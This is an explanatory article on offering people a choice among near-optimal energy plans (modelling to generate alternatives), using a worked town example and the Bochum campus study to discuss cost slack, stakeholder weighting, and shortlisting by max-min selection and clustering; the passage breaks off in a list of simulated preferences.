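# Offering people a choice among near-optimal plans: how it is done, how people choose, and whether it works as a safeguard for AI-written plans

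## Why planners offer several good plans instead of the single best one

An optimisation model describes a planning problem mathematically. It contains quantities that a planner can choose (how many wind turbines to build, and where), constraints (supply must meet demand in every hour) and an objective, which is a score that a computer program minimises or maximises within those constraints. In energy planning the objective is usually cost. The models that *G-ORACLE* (2026) covers, for instance, set the capacity, mix and operation of an energy system to minimise its total cost within technical, environmental and regulatory limits. The program returns one "least-cost" plan, meaning that no other plan that meets the constraints costs less in the model at the prices the modellers entered.

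Since the late 1970s, some planners have used their models to produce a set of plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest one but look quite different from it, and have let officials, residents or companies choose among them. AI systems can now write sets of plans too, so the practice has also become a possible safeguard. A person who can compare several plans might turn down a bad one. The original reasons for the practice have nothing to do with AI, and a small example can show them.

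### A town and six plans

Suppose a town must decide what shares of its energy supply should come from wind, solar and imported fuel. Its model finds that plan A costs the least, and the table sets A's cost at 100. The other five plans also meet every constraint.

| Plan | Wind (%) | Solar (%) | Imported fuel (%) | Cost | Within 5% of least cost | Within 10% of least cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
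| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | yes | yes |
| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 101 | yes | yes |
| C | 62 | 5 | 33 | 101 | yes | yes |
| D | 20 | 40 | 40 | 106 | no | yes |
| E | 10 | 20 | 70 | 108 | no | yes |
| F | 35 | 45 | 20 | 109 | no | yes |

On cost alone, the model ranks A first, B and C tied for second, then D, E and F. But suppose the turbines would stand on a ridge above the town, and each percentage point of wind bothers residents as much as 0.18 points of extra cost. Adding 0.18 times the wind share to each plan's cost gives 110.8 for A and 109.6 for D. D is now the best plan, followed by E at 109.8, but a report containing only the least-cost plan would have left D out.

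An unmodelled objective is something people care about that the model does not score. E. D. Brill based his argument on such omissions in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). He thought that models of his day rested on an optimistic search for "the answer", even though their equations left out important elements of public planning. *Genetic algorithm approaches for addressing unmodeled objectives in optimization problems* (2000) treats such omissions as always present in public-sector problems, and as something that can determine whether people accept a solution.

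Modellers should include the ridge in the model if they know about it and can put a number on it. But they often learn about it only when residents see a plan and object, and even then the residents may not be able to give a number. Residents need to supply less information when they choose among finished plans. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, point out that their method needs only a list of the designs people picked most often, not their reasons. This assumes that people recognise what they want when they see it, which is a psychological claim that an energy model cannot test.

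Planners also have reason to look past the cheapest plan because the prices in the model may be wrong. Lombardi and Pfenninger note that many of the designs a least-cost run leaves out lie within the range of uncertainty about cost. In the town, by the same arithmetic as before, D is the cheapest plan if wind turns out to cost 0.18 points more per percentage point of supply than the modellers assumed. That error would be 18% of the average cost of supply in plan A, which is plausible for a forecast that runs over decades. Modellers can test for it by changing the price of wind and running the model again. An unmodelled objective is a stronger argument for offering several plans, because modellers don't know which number to change, or that a number is missing.

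### Cost slack, the near-optimal space and the Pareto front

How much more than the least cost is "slightly more"? Planners fix a cost slack, a margin that they express as a percentage above the least cost. If cost₀ is the least cost and s is the slack, a plan stays in consideration when it is feasible (it meets all the constraints) and

cost ≤ (1 + s) × cost₀.

A plan that passes is near-optimal, and all such plans together make up the near-optimal space. For the town, a slack of 5% sets the limit at 105, and only A, B and C pass. A slack of 10% raises the limit to 110, and all six pass. The choice of slack matters a good deal to the people under the ridge, because A, B and C all get 55% to 62% of the supply from wind.

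Lombardi and Pfenninger used a 10% cost margin in their model of Portugal. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of ways to import fuels made with renewable electricity, also used 10%, but measured it from the least cost of each import pathway separately, so even an expensive pathway has near-optimal designs of its own. A 10% margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cost it is measured from.

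Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) uses an optimisation model to find plans that cost little more than the best one but differ from it. After Brill's 1979 paper, he and his co-workers demonstrated a version of MGA on a land-use problem in 1982. Joseph DeCarolis introduced it to the study of energy futures in 2011.

In a real model most quantities vary continuously, so the near-optimal space contains infinitely many plans and cannot be listed in full. According to *G-ORACLE*, most MGA methods approximate the space by solving the model repeatedly. The modeller first solves for least cost, then turns cost into a limit, using the inequality above, and sets a new goal, such as the least possible wind. The program returns the plan that goes furthest in that direction within the limit. The modeller records it, picks another direction and solves again.

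Applied to the town's six plans with a slack of 10%, a search for the least wind gives E, a search for the least imported fuel gives F, and a search for the most wind gives C. Minimising or maximising one source at a time never finds plan D, because D has neither the most nor the least of any source. The modeller has to combine sources to find it. For example, minimising twice the wind share plus the import share gives D, which scores 80, while E and F both score 90. The study of fuel imports combines quantities in this way, using weighted sums of five capacities: solar, wind, batteries, hydrogen tanks and the electrolysers that make the hydrogen. Lombardi and Pfenninger point out that no one can compute every design of a large system, so modellers have to decide what kind of variety to look for before they know which trade-offs matter to the people who will choose.

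An older way to get several plans out of a model is to score more than one objective. The Pareto front is the set of plans that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose the town's model scores cost and imported fuel and aims to keep both low. A planner who shows people the front would then show them only A and F, because A is cheaper than B with the same imports and better than C, D and E on both objectives.

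But D may be the one they want. Suppose a resident cares about all of it, and considers each percentage point of wind as bad as 0.25 points of cost and each point of imports as bad as 0.2. D has the lowest total for her, at 119, followed by B at 120.75, A at 121 and F at 121.75, with C and E higher. She is right to prefer D to A, even though A beats it on everything the model scores. Brill made this point against the multiobjective models of the 1970s as well as the least-cost ones. He argued that when a model omits something, the best plan may lie behind the front, in what he called the inferior region.

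The weakness of this argument is that it can justify considering almost any plan. Adding wind as a third objective puts B, D and E on the front with A and F. If a farmer objects to solar panels on good land and that becomes an objective too, C joins them because it has only 5% solar. The possibility of an unmodelled objective is therefore a reason to consider plans off the front, but it doesn't help decide which of them deserve attention. The cost slack limits the search, and within that limit MGA generates varied plans in the hope that some will cover what the model lacks. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploring the near-optimal space makes it more likely that some plans reflect objectives outside the model. It also warns that when modellers choose the variety without asking anyone, the plans may match what people want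 only by accident.

### Who does what, and what a menu looks like

The menu is the set of plans, or the range of settings, that people see. The menu-setter decides what goes on it, and may be a planner, a model or an AI system. The chooser is the official, resident or reviewer who picks from it.

Every plan the model returns meets its constraints, so the chooser need not check whether there is enough electricity in January. That guarantee does not extend to constraints outside the model. If the fields that D and F need for their solar panels belong to someone who will not sell, neither plan can be built, even though both are feasible in the model. The menu-setter decides how much slack to allow, which directions to search and how many plans to show. The chooser judges whatever the model leaves out, but that judgement can affect the outcome only if the plans on the menu differ in the respect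 the chooser cares about. A, B and C all fill the ridge with turbines, so a choice among them does not help a resident who objects to turbines.

Someone has to choose which plans to offer because the full set is too large. Lombardi and Pfenninger generated 260 designs for Portugal. Bergup and colleagues generated 691 for the energy supply of one university campus in Bochum. They also mention an earlier project in which participants found the large set of alternatives hard to interpret. Planners have developed several ways to shorten such a set or make it easier to navigate.

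The simplest way to offer a choice of plans is a short list. *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) defines the technique as generating a small number of different solutions for a decision-maker to consider, and reports experimental evidence that people decide better with a few different plans than with a set of similar ones. Plans A, D and F would make such a list, while A, B and C are more like the similar plans a modeller gets by slightly changing the inputs.

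A ranked list keeps all the plans and puts them in order. Bergup and colleagues ranked their 691 plans using multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores each plan on several objectives and weights the objectives according to what people say in interviews. The resident above, with her weights of 0.25 and 0.2, would see the plans in the order D, B, A, F, C, E. Her neighbour, with other weights, would see a different order, and comparing the two lists shows where they could agree.

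Sliders offer a range of settings instead of separate plans. When the chooser lowers wind, the other shares and the cost adjust. This works when the model is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. Half of D plus half of F gives 27.5% wind, 42.5% solar and 30% imports, at a cost of at most 107.5, and the computer can work that out without solving the model again. Blending fails when a choice is all or nothing, because an equal blend of a plan with a new harbour and a plan without one would contain half a harbour. Lombardi and Pfenninger describe a preprint by Lau and colleagues that interpolates between known plans to make the search fast enough for a live session.

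Finally, some tools search again on request. In Lombardi and Pfenninger's scheme, people explore a first set of plans, for instance on a website, and pick their favourites. The software flags any main component of a favourite, such as battery capacity, that differs from the set's average by more than 15%. It then searches further in those directions, so that the next set holds more plans of the kind people liked. Their test used no real people. They assumed five preferences, such as low dependence on imports, and had the computer pick favourites to match. The test can therefore show that the search responds to preferences, but not how residents would use the website.

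### How much the computer decides

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale for dividing this kind of work between people and machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In the condensed version that most later authors cite, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them down to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At levels 6 to 9 the person can only veto in time or hear about it afterwards, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

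A report that recommends the least-cost plan sits at level 4, and a short list sits at level 3. Sliders come close to level 2, but only for plans within the slack. A ranked list is harder to place because it contains every plan, as at level 2, but someone in a hurry who reads only the top line in effect gets a single suggestion, as at level 4. Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how much is automated in data-analysis systems where person and software share the initiative.

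The level does not measure how much say the person has. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale as guidance for design. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, add that the original table ran to three pages and described a single decisive step. They also raise an objection that applies to any menu. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the computer may hold more power than the person who chooses. A town clerk who offers plans A, B and C has moved from level 4 to level 3, but the town will still get at least 55% wind whichever it picks.

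Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts automation and human control on separate scales instead of one, and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. On that view, a tool that computes a new plan whenever a resident asks for less wind is highly automated and gives her a good deal of control. A fixed list of three plans from the same software may involve just as much automation, but it gives her less control because she can't ask for a fourth.

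## Settling who takes part, which objectives count and how much extra cost is allowed

Before the program generates any alternatives, somebody decides whom to ask, which of their concerns should guide the search, which technologies the model may use, and how far above the least cost a plan may go. For example, a town might be offered three plans that all fill a ridge with turbines because a modeller allowed only 5% extra cost, which excluded the three plans that didn't. The clerk who presents the plans may have had no part in that decision.

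Modellers often make all of these choices alone. Two projects at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany help show what changes when they ask other people first, because the second project reused the first one's computer model. The university has 37,600 students and 6,500 employees. It used 209 GWh of energy in 2019, about half of it for heating, and most of the heat comes from gas-fired plants that an outside company runs. State law sets a target of ending the region's greenhouse gas emissions by 2045, so both projects looked for ways to supply the campus with energy without emissions in that year.

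### The first project: modellers guess at interests

In the first project, run by Katharina Esser and her co-workers, stakeholders met the modellers to define the problem, then exchanged data with them while the model was being built (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025, *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition*). The modellers computed the least-cost plan before anyone decided how much extra cost to allow or which quantities the search should vary. That order makes sense, because people need to know what the cheapest plan costs and contains to judge whether 5% extra is a lot. A later workshop reviewed the whole process so that other institutions could copy it.

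Bergup and colleagues, who ran the second project, write that stakeholders' interests did not guide the variety of plans in the first project. This fits the account above if the discussions covered which technologies to vary but not why anyone would want more or less of them.

In a talk on the project, *Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply*, Esser (2024) presented five example plans and suggested whom each might suit. Some plans traded a wide mix of technologies against the effort of building and maintaining them, and two others might fit well with research and teaching. The second project's interviews allow a rough check on these guesses. One participant gave no weight to a diverse energy mix because more kinds of equipment need more staff, so the modellers had identified a real trade-off. But research and teaching do not appear among the eleven measures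 that came out of the interviews, perhaps because nobody raised them or because nobody could find a way to measure them.

Participants in the first project found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Bergup and colleagues suggest this was because the project described plans by their technologies, so a person who cared about noise, staffing or price shocks had to work out what 12 MW of heat pumps would mean for those things. This is plausible, but the number of plans could also have caused the difficulty. The second project can't settle the question, because it used a formula to evaluate the plans on people's behalf.

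### Whom to ask

Bergup and colleagues drew up a list of people and groups, then asked their interviewees who else belonged on it, a method called snowball sampling. In the first round they interviewed 16 people from ten groups, including the university's managers and building staff, student and employee representatives, the state agency that owns the buildings, utility companies, energy experts and a climate initiative. Twelve of them came back for the second round. Two of the twelve answered jointly, so the study has eleven sets of preferences.

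The two utility representatives, the only participants who supply energy for a living, did not come back. They had helped decide what the search should look for, but they had no influence on how the plans ranked. Bergup and colleagues put the dropouts down mainly to lack of time.

Snowball sampling reaches people whom the first interviewees know or think of. Two students represented a student body of 37,600, and none of the ten groups represents the people who live around the campus, although truck deliveries became one of the study's measures.

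Inviting one person from every department and interest group may not be enough to fix this. When Bergup and colleagues compared the eleven final rankings from Bochum, the participants who agreed with each other came from different institutional groups, so a person's job was a poor guide to what they wanted from the energy supply. A sample of eleven is weak evidence, but it suggests that a planner should look for people who disagree about the plans, and not only for people with different job titles.

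### Turning concerns into directions of search

The second project follows value-focused thinking, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's term for asking what people want to achieve before looking at any options. In the first interviews, participants named their own objectives before interviewers prompted them with a list from earlier studies. The researchers sorted the answers into five broad objectives and chose eleven attributes that they could measure or estimate for every plan.

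| Broad objective | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Economic performance | yearly running cost; yearly investment cost; staff needed |
| Environmental sustainability | primary energy use per unit supplied; impact of land use |
| Security of supply | exposure to price swings; diversity of energy sources |
| Feasibility | regulatory burden; technical burden |
| Quality of stay on campus | campus area needed; truck deliveries per year |

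A least-cost model scores only the two cost items. The other nine are unmodelled objectives of the kind Brill worried about. One of them is truck deliveries, which a modeller could easily overlook.

The search still works on technologies, so the researchers translated the attributes into groups of technologies. A "driver" group contains technologies that raise an attribute a lot, and an "avoider" group contains technologies that contribute little to it. Only two technologies cause truck deliveries, a boiler that burns wood pellets and a combined heat and power plant that burns biological waste, so they form the driver group for that attribute. The program then minimises or maximises a group's output within the cost limit. Where an attribute has both groups, the program also maximises one group's output while minimising the other's in the same run. The diversity of the energy mix depends on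 all the technologies together and has no drivers, so the researchers left it out of the search and scored it afterwards.

The translation is imperfect because when the program has to cut a group's combined output, it cuts whichever member is cheapest to cut, which may not be the one causing the trouble. Bergup and colleagues say this is most likely when slack is low and the budget covers only the cheap change.

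For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary search that varied 13 technologies one at a time. The groups built from people's objectives gave a clearly wider range on investment cost, staff, technical burden and campus area. On most other attributes the ordinary search covered nearly the whole range, and on land use it covered slightly more than the groups did.

Even the gain on those four is hard to credit to the interviews. In all four cases, the objective-based search varied how much equipment the university would build, while the ordinary search varied only how much energy each technology would produce. The objective-based search also had far more runs, 112 at each slack level compared with 26. A modeller could have made both changes without interviewing anyone. The interviews seem to have mattered more at the next stage, because without them the plans could have been scored only on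 cost and technology.

Lombardi and Pfenninger also hold that modellers should not choose the directions alone, because their own biases would affect the choice, but they have people react to a first set of plans instead of stating objectives beforehand. People's reactions won't reveal a concern if all the plans are alike on it, while people in an interview may not think of a concern until a plan offends them. The two approaches can be combined, and the five preferences that Lombardi and Pfenninger simulated for Portugal already drew on interviews there.

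### Weights, value curves and the power mean

In the second round, the researchers asked each participant for the information needed to rank the plans with MCDA. They obtained weights with the swing method, in which the participant imagines a plan that performs as badly as possible on everything and says which attribute she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the other swings against it. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights that add up to 1.

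The resident from the town, for example, counts a percentage point of wind as 0.25 points of cost and a percentage point of imports as 0.2. Across the six plans, wind ranges from 10% to 62%, a swing worth 13 points of cost to her. Imports range from 20% to 70%, a swing worth 10, and cost ranges from 100 to 109, a swing worth 9. So wind gets 100 points, imports 77 and cost 69, which gives her weights of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28.

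The method asks about swings because she can't say how important cost is until she knows how much it varies. With a slack of 5%, only A, B and C remain. Wind now varies by 7 points, cost by 1 and imports by 3, so with the same preferences she should give weights of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. If she answers from her general views and gives the same weights both times, at least one of the rankings will misrepresent her preferences. At Bochum the ranges came from all 691 plans, so the decision to allow 30% extra cost also affected what the weights meant.

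The researchers next used bisection to draw value curves, which convert each attribute into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the worst plan needs 1,000 truck deliveries a year and the best needs none. The interviewer looks for the number in between that splits the improvement into two parts the participant values equally. If she says that going from 1,000 to 700 is as good as going from 700 to zero, then 700 scores 0.5, and a smooth curve through the three points gives the remaining scores. Like her, most participants cared more about improvements where performance was poor. To save time, the researchers used bisection only for the attributes that mattered most to each person and drew straight lines for the rest.

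The last step combines the scores. The simplest rule multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, so that a very good score on one attribute can make up for a terrible one on another. The interviewers tested this by describing hypothetical plans and asking whether participants considered them equally good. Most rejected the implications of simple addition. The researchers therefore used a weighted power mean:

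V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … )^(1/γ)

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the scores, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and γ (gamma) controls how far good scores can compensate for bad ones. At γ = 1 the formula is simple addition. Take two attributes with equal weights, a lopsided plan that scores 0.9 and 0.1, and a balanced plan that scores 0.5 on both. At γ = 1 they tie at 0.5. Bergup and colleagues set γ at 0.2. The balanced plan still gets 0.5, but for the lopsided one the formula gives

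(0.5 × 0.9^0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1^0.2)^5 = (0.5 × 0.979 + 0.5 × 0.631)^5 ≈ 0.34.

The other plan would now need about 0.26 on its weak attribute, instead of 0.1, to tie with the balanced plan. If its weak score falls from 0.1 to 0, its total drops from 0.34 to 0.03. Because a score of 0 belongs to the worst level in the whole set, the formula is very sensitive to how bad the worst plans are, which depends on which plans the modellers generated and not on anything the participant said.

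Bergup and colleagues acknowledge that using 0.2 for all eleven people is a rough approximation, and they varied the value in a sensitivity analysis. A value of 0.2 is probably closer to what the participants meant than plain addition. Lombardi and Pfenninger used plain addition with equal weights to find the best compromise among their five simulated preferences, so a design could count as a good compromise while failing one of the five groups completely.

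### What the Bochum rankings showed

The researchers ran 138 searches at each of the five slacks (1, 5, 10, 20 and 30%). This produced 690 plans, or 691 with the least-cost plan. Some are identical because the researchers assigned technologies to groups in two ways, which sometimes produced the same group.

The least-cost plan ranked between about 50th and 200th for the eleven participants, and in the top 10% for only three of them. Bergup and colleagues conclude that people seem to accept extra cost in return for other benefits. The rankings support this, but less strongly than they may appear to, because even at 200th the least-cost plan ranked above about 70% of the set. Many plans also had nearly the same total value, so a gap of a hundred places may reflect only a small difference in how much a person likes two plans, and the duplicates widen the gaps in rank further.

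No plan was in the top 10% of all eleven participants' rankings. Nearly every technology was optional across the full set of plans, but in the top 10% of every participant's ranking, the deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data centre both ran at their maximum. Participants disagreed about whether to supply the rest of the heat with electricity or by burning biological material, mostly because they differed over cost, environment and security of supply.

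A procedure like this can record a refusal to answer as a preference. One participant, who had long professional experience in the field, declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that the chosen attributes did not allow a general answer. Bergup and colleagues then describe the same person as one of two who gave the environment relatively low weight and whose rankings differed sharply from most of the others. The formula cannot represent the difference between an expert who thinks the question is badly posed and someone who doesn't care about the answer.

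The researchers held all of these interviews separately. As a next step, they suggest a joint workshop where participants could discuss the trade-offs and look for a compromise.

### How large the slack should be

Bergup and colleagues allowed up to 30% extra cost because, they write, people generally accept that much. The paper they cite, Trutnevyte's *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2016), is much more cautious. Trutnevyte reports interviews in Switzerland in which various stakeholders said they would accept 30% higher costs if the energy system met other goals, such as environmental protection or independence. She calls this the only evidence there is, and warns that what people say they would pay may not match what happens in the real world. The same warning applies to the Bochum preferences, because a student representative who weighs running costs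 against truck deliveries in an interview doesn't pay the heating bill.

Trutnevyte modelled the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014, using the actual fuel prices, technology costs and demand as far as she could reconstruct them. She then compared the model's least-cost path with what the country built. The real system cost 9% to 23% more, depending on the assumptions.

In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) interpret this result mainly as a sign that decision-makers valued some features of the system more than the money they would have saved. That may be part of the explanation, but the model was given the later prices, which the companies that built the power stations had to guess. Part of the 9% to 23% must come from bad luck and bad forecasts, which nobody chose to pay for, so the range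 is a poor estimate of how much extra cost people will accept. It does show that a modeller in 1990 who allowed 5% extra cost would have excluded the system that Britain went on to build.

There is little evidence for any particular limit on extra cost. Lombardi and colleagues say that modellers often default to a limit between 2% and 20%, and that history and a few pilot studies give this range only narrow support. One of the pilots, in Longyearbyen on Svalbard, found people willing to pay more than the least cost.

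A small slack is easier to defend to whoever pays, and in many models it already allows very different plans. Esser found that 1% extra cost gave wide scope for choice on the Bochum campus. Lombardi and colleagues compared six studies of European and American energy systems and found that 2% extra cost can change wind capacity by up to 47%, and solar capacity by up to 68%, of the total renewable capacity in the least-cost plan.

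Allowing a large extra cost can produce plans with equipment that would never run. The researchers at Bochum found this in some plans when they allowed more than 5% extra cost and set the program to maximise a group of technologies. The leftover budget let the program add equipment just to increase the total. The researchers left those plans out of their charts of investment cost and staffing.

A large slack is useful because people may want expensive plans. In the town, every plan with less than 55% wind costs at least 6% more than plan A. A planner can remove expensive plans later, but nobody can choose a plan that was never generated. However, a search that pushes one technology as far as the budget allows will usually spend the whole budget, so a single run at 30% slack would mostly return plans that cost about 30% more and few cheap alternatives. Running the search at several slacks,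 as Bergup and colleagues did, partly solves this by giving people both cheap and expensive plans, each of which can be shown with its price.

Lombardi and colleagues recommend stating the slack openly and testing tighter and wider values. This seems right, given how little anyone knows about the correct value. But testing more values makes the list of plans longer, and the stakeholders in Esser's study already struggled with theirs, so someone then has to shorten it.

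### Options that nobody can choose

Increasing the slack cannot add an option that the model doesn't contain. At Bochum, the climate target ruled out the existing gas plants in 2045, and physical limits ruled out other options. The modellers allowed at most 1,030 boreholes for ground-source heat pumps, based on the open land on campus and the spacing that boreholes need. This limits the heat from that source to about 48 GWh a year, against a projected heating demand of 103 GWh. The grid supplied at least 90% of the electricity in every plan, so anyone who wanted the campus to generate most of its own power had no such plan to choose.

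Participants also suggested options, including waste heat from a nearby wastewater treatment plant and heat storage, but the researchers had no cost or technical data for these and left them out. Several people named technical reliability as an important objective, but neither the model nor the ranking includes it. These omissions could affect the study's clearest finding, that all eleven people's best plans rely on one deep geothermal plant running at its maximum. Someone worried about breakdowns might have ranked those plans lower or wanted heat storage to go with them.

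In the town, suppose the modellers decide that farmland is off limits and drop D and F, the two plans with the most solar. The resident's first choice was D, at 119. Her best remaining plan is B, at 120.75. The loss is small by her own measure, but she goes from a plan with 20% wind to one with 55%. She also can't tell that any plans were dropped, because the ranking compares only the plans it contains. Asking people what is missing is the only protection, and it works best before the modellers have finished the model. Some options were missing in Longyearbyen as well.

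Modellers sometimes exclude too much by turning a preference into a rule. Lombardi and colleagues note that limits such as public tolerance for turbines are blurry, but an ordinary cost-minimising model can only treat them as strict. If residents say they would like no more than about 30% wind and the modeller enters this as a constraint, plan F is excluded because it has 35%. But F also has the lowest imports of the six plans, and some of those residents might have accepted five extra percentage points of wind in exchange. It's safer to make wind a direction of search and let people see what they would give up at each level.

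A similar check applies to technologies a modeller plans to drop because the least-cost plan doesn't use them. Lombardi and colleagues advise maximising the use of each one within the allowed extra cost before calling it unnecessary, which takes one extra run per technology. For options without good data, like the wastewater heat, a modeller could enter a low and a high guess at the price. If the option appears in people's favourite plans even at the high price, it's worth paying someone to find the real price.

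## Making a short list whose plans really differ

The searches at Bochum produced 691 plans, and Lombardi and Pfenninger generated 260 for Portugal. Both sets are too large for a town council to compare. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* gives the usual requirements for a final set. The scenarios should be plausible, few enough for people to compare, and different enough to cover a range of futures.

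Keeping the three cheapest plans is the easiest way to shorten a list, but it fails the last requirement. For the town, it gives plans A, B and C, which all fill the ridge with turbines, so a resident who dislikes turbines would see them as the same plan.

### The max-min rule

To do better, the planner needs to measure how far apart two plans are. A simple measure is the sum of the differences between their shares, ignoring plus and minus signs. A and B differ by 5 points of wind, 5 of solar and none of imports, so their distance is 10. Any share that one source loses goes to another, so half the distance is the part of the town's supply that would come from a different source. That is 5% of the supply for a move from A to B, and half of it for a move from A to E.

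| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 84 | 104 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 84 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 100 | 90 | 104 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| F | 70 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

The max-min rule builds the list one plan at a time. It starts with A, the least-cost plan, and adds the plan farthest from it, which is E, at a distance of 100. It then measures the distance from each remaining plan to the nearest chosen plan. That distance is 70 for F, 60 for D and 10 for both B and C. The rule adds F because its distance is the largest, making the list A, E and F.

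The rule uses the distance to the nearest chosen plan because a near-copy of one plan adds little, however much it differs from the others. C is 104 away from E, the largest distance in the table, but only 10 away from A.

The closest two plans among A, E and F are 70 apart, compared with 10 among A, B and C. C, E and F would be a better trio, since they are all at least 80 apart, but the rule misses it because it always keeps its starting plan, A. That seems acceptable, because A is the least-cost plan and people can use it to judge what the others cost.

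The rule also helps a planner decide how long the list should be. The second and third plans were 100 and 70 away from the nearest plan already on the list. A fourth plan, D, would be 40 away and a fifth only 10, so the planner could reasonably stop at three or four. But the resident who minds both wind and imports likes D best, at 119 by her own measure. If the list stopped at three, her best choice would be A, at 121, and she would end up supporting 60% wind. Max-min selection tends to leave out compromises like D because it favours plans at the edges, and compromises are usually in the middle.

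### Clustering

Clustering starts from the same distances but sorts the plans into groups of similar ones, and the planner then shows one plan from each group. In the town, A, B and C join first, because B and C are each only 10 away from A. D and F, which are 40 apart, join next. That leaves three groups, with E on its own. If the planner shows the cheapest plan from each group, the list is A, D and E, which includes the resident's favourite, D, but she loses that option if the planner picks F to represent D's group.

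It's safer to show a real plan from each group than the group's average, which may not be feasible in a model with all-or-nothing choices.

Common clustering methods are also affected by how many similar plans the search returns. If it returns 200 variations on one wind-heavy plan and five of each other kind, many of the groups may end up among the 200. The search may have returned so many only because the modeller told the program to look there. Max-min selection isn't affected by the number of similar plans, but a single odd plan can distort its results more easily, which matters a great deal when the plans don't come from an optimisation model.

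One way to make a short list is to generate a long list of plans and then choose from it. The EXPANSE model, described in *Understanding alternatives for the Swiss electricity sector transition under deep uncertainty* (2016), samples many near-optimal scenarios and then selects a maximally diverse subset. In their review, Lombardi and colleagues mention studies that use clustering or stakeholders' input to pick the most promising plans for further tests. According to *Funplex* (2024), some variants of modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) produce a small number of maximally different plans without first making a long list, but these searches take a long time to give a good picture of the whole near-optimal space.

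A selection rule can shortlist only plans that the search has found. *ORACLE* (2025) compared several MGA methods on a large model of the Swiss energy system and found that they left significant areas of the near-optimal space unexplored. Its own method builds two approximations of the space, one contained within it and one enclosing it, and refines both until the gap between them is small enough. The modeller can use the gap to judge how much could still be missing, which is not possible from a list of 260 plans alone. The method works only for convex models.

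### What counts as different

The distance in the table compares technologies, and a different measure would give a different list. If the town's reports combined wind and solar as "local renewables", the distance between A and D would fall from 80 to 20, and the distance between A and B would be zero. A list based on those distances would not distinguish a plan with 60% wind from one with 20%.

Comparing plans by their shares can also hide differences in location. Suppose one plan puts all the turbines on a ridge and another spreads the same amount of wind power over three sites. Their shares are identical, so the distance between them is zero and a selection rule will treat the second plan as a duplicate, even though it may be the only one that people living under the ridge would want.

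Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger (2022), in *What is redundant and what is not?*, tested how much this matters in a model of Europe's power system with 97 locations. They used the oldest form of MGA, called hop, skip and jump, which penalises whatever earlier plans relied on and then searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty. In their version, the penalties apply to each technology in each place, so wind can be penalised in one region but not in another.

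They compared four ways of setting the penalties, each with a 10% cost slack and 210 plans:

- a fixed penalty for everything an earlier plan had built;
- a penalty proportional to how much of a site's potential an earlier plan had used;
- random penalties;
- a penalty based on the distance from the average of all earlier plans.

The random penalties and those based on the average produced more variety in the mix of technologies. The fixed penalties and those based on site potential produced fewer mixes but more variety in where the technologies were placed.

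The researchers then looked for plans that would suit someone with two wishes: no bioenergy, and onshore wind at least 20% less concentrated in any one region than in the least-cost plan. The fixed penalties and the average-based penalties produced no such plan among their 210. Random penalties and the site-potential method did, but the best plan from random penalties had about three times as much onshore wind as the best from the site-potential method. A modeller using only one of the two unsuccessful methods could have wrongly told people that avoiding bioenergy requires large wind hubs. When the researchers reduced the pull towards extreme amounts of each technology, none of the four methods produced a plan that met both wishes.

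Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger conclude that modellers can't call any feasible plan redundant in advance. That is true in principle, but someone still has to leave out most plans. They suggest first combining the average-based and site-potential methods, then refining the set using people's reactions.

Comparing plans one technology at a time can also hide gaps. Berntsen and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Ensuring diversity of national energy scenarios*, checked the Swiss electricity scenarios published by various organisations. The scenarios covered the range for each technology well, but some combinations were missing. For 2035, none paired high electricity demand with a larger build-out of renewables. Berntsen and Trutnevyte proposed six more scenarios to fill such gaps. The town's list of A, E and F has a similar gap. It covers nearly the full range of wind, solar and imports, but none of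 its plans combines little wind with moderate imports, as D does.

One remedy is to measure the distance between plans by what people said they cared about, replacing shares of technology with the eleven attributes from the Bochum interviews, such as truck deliveries and staff. These attributes have different units, so the planner would first have to rescale them, for instance by dividing each difference by the attribute's range. Even weighting the rescaled attributes equally is a judgement about what matters, and a planner that favours one plan could choose a scale that keeps rival plans off the list.

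### A second search guided by people's first choices

An analyst can show people a first set of plans, see which they pick and search again, instead of guessing the right distance. Lombardi and Pfenninger tested a version of this, which they call human-in-the-loop MGA, on a model of Portugal's energy system in 2050, using simulated preferences instead of real people.

The program first generated 260 designs within 10% of the least cost. For 80 of them, it only tried to make each design differ from earlier ones in both technology and location. For the other 180, it also pushed one of nine technologies, such as offshore wind or batteries, as high or as low as possible.

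**The favourites.** The researchers assumed five preferences:

- low dependence on imported energy;
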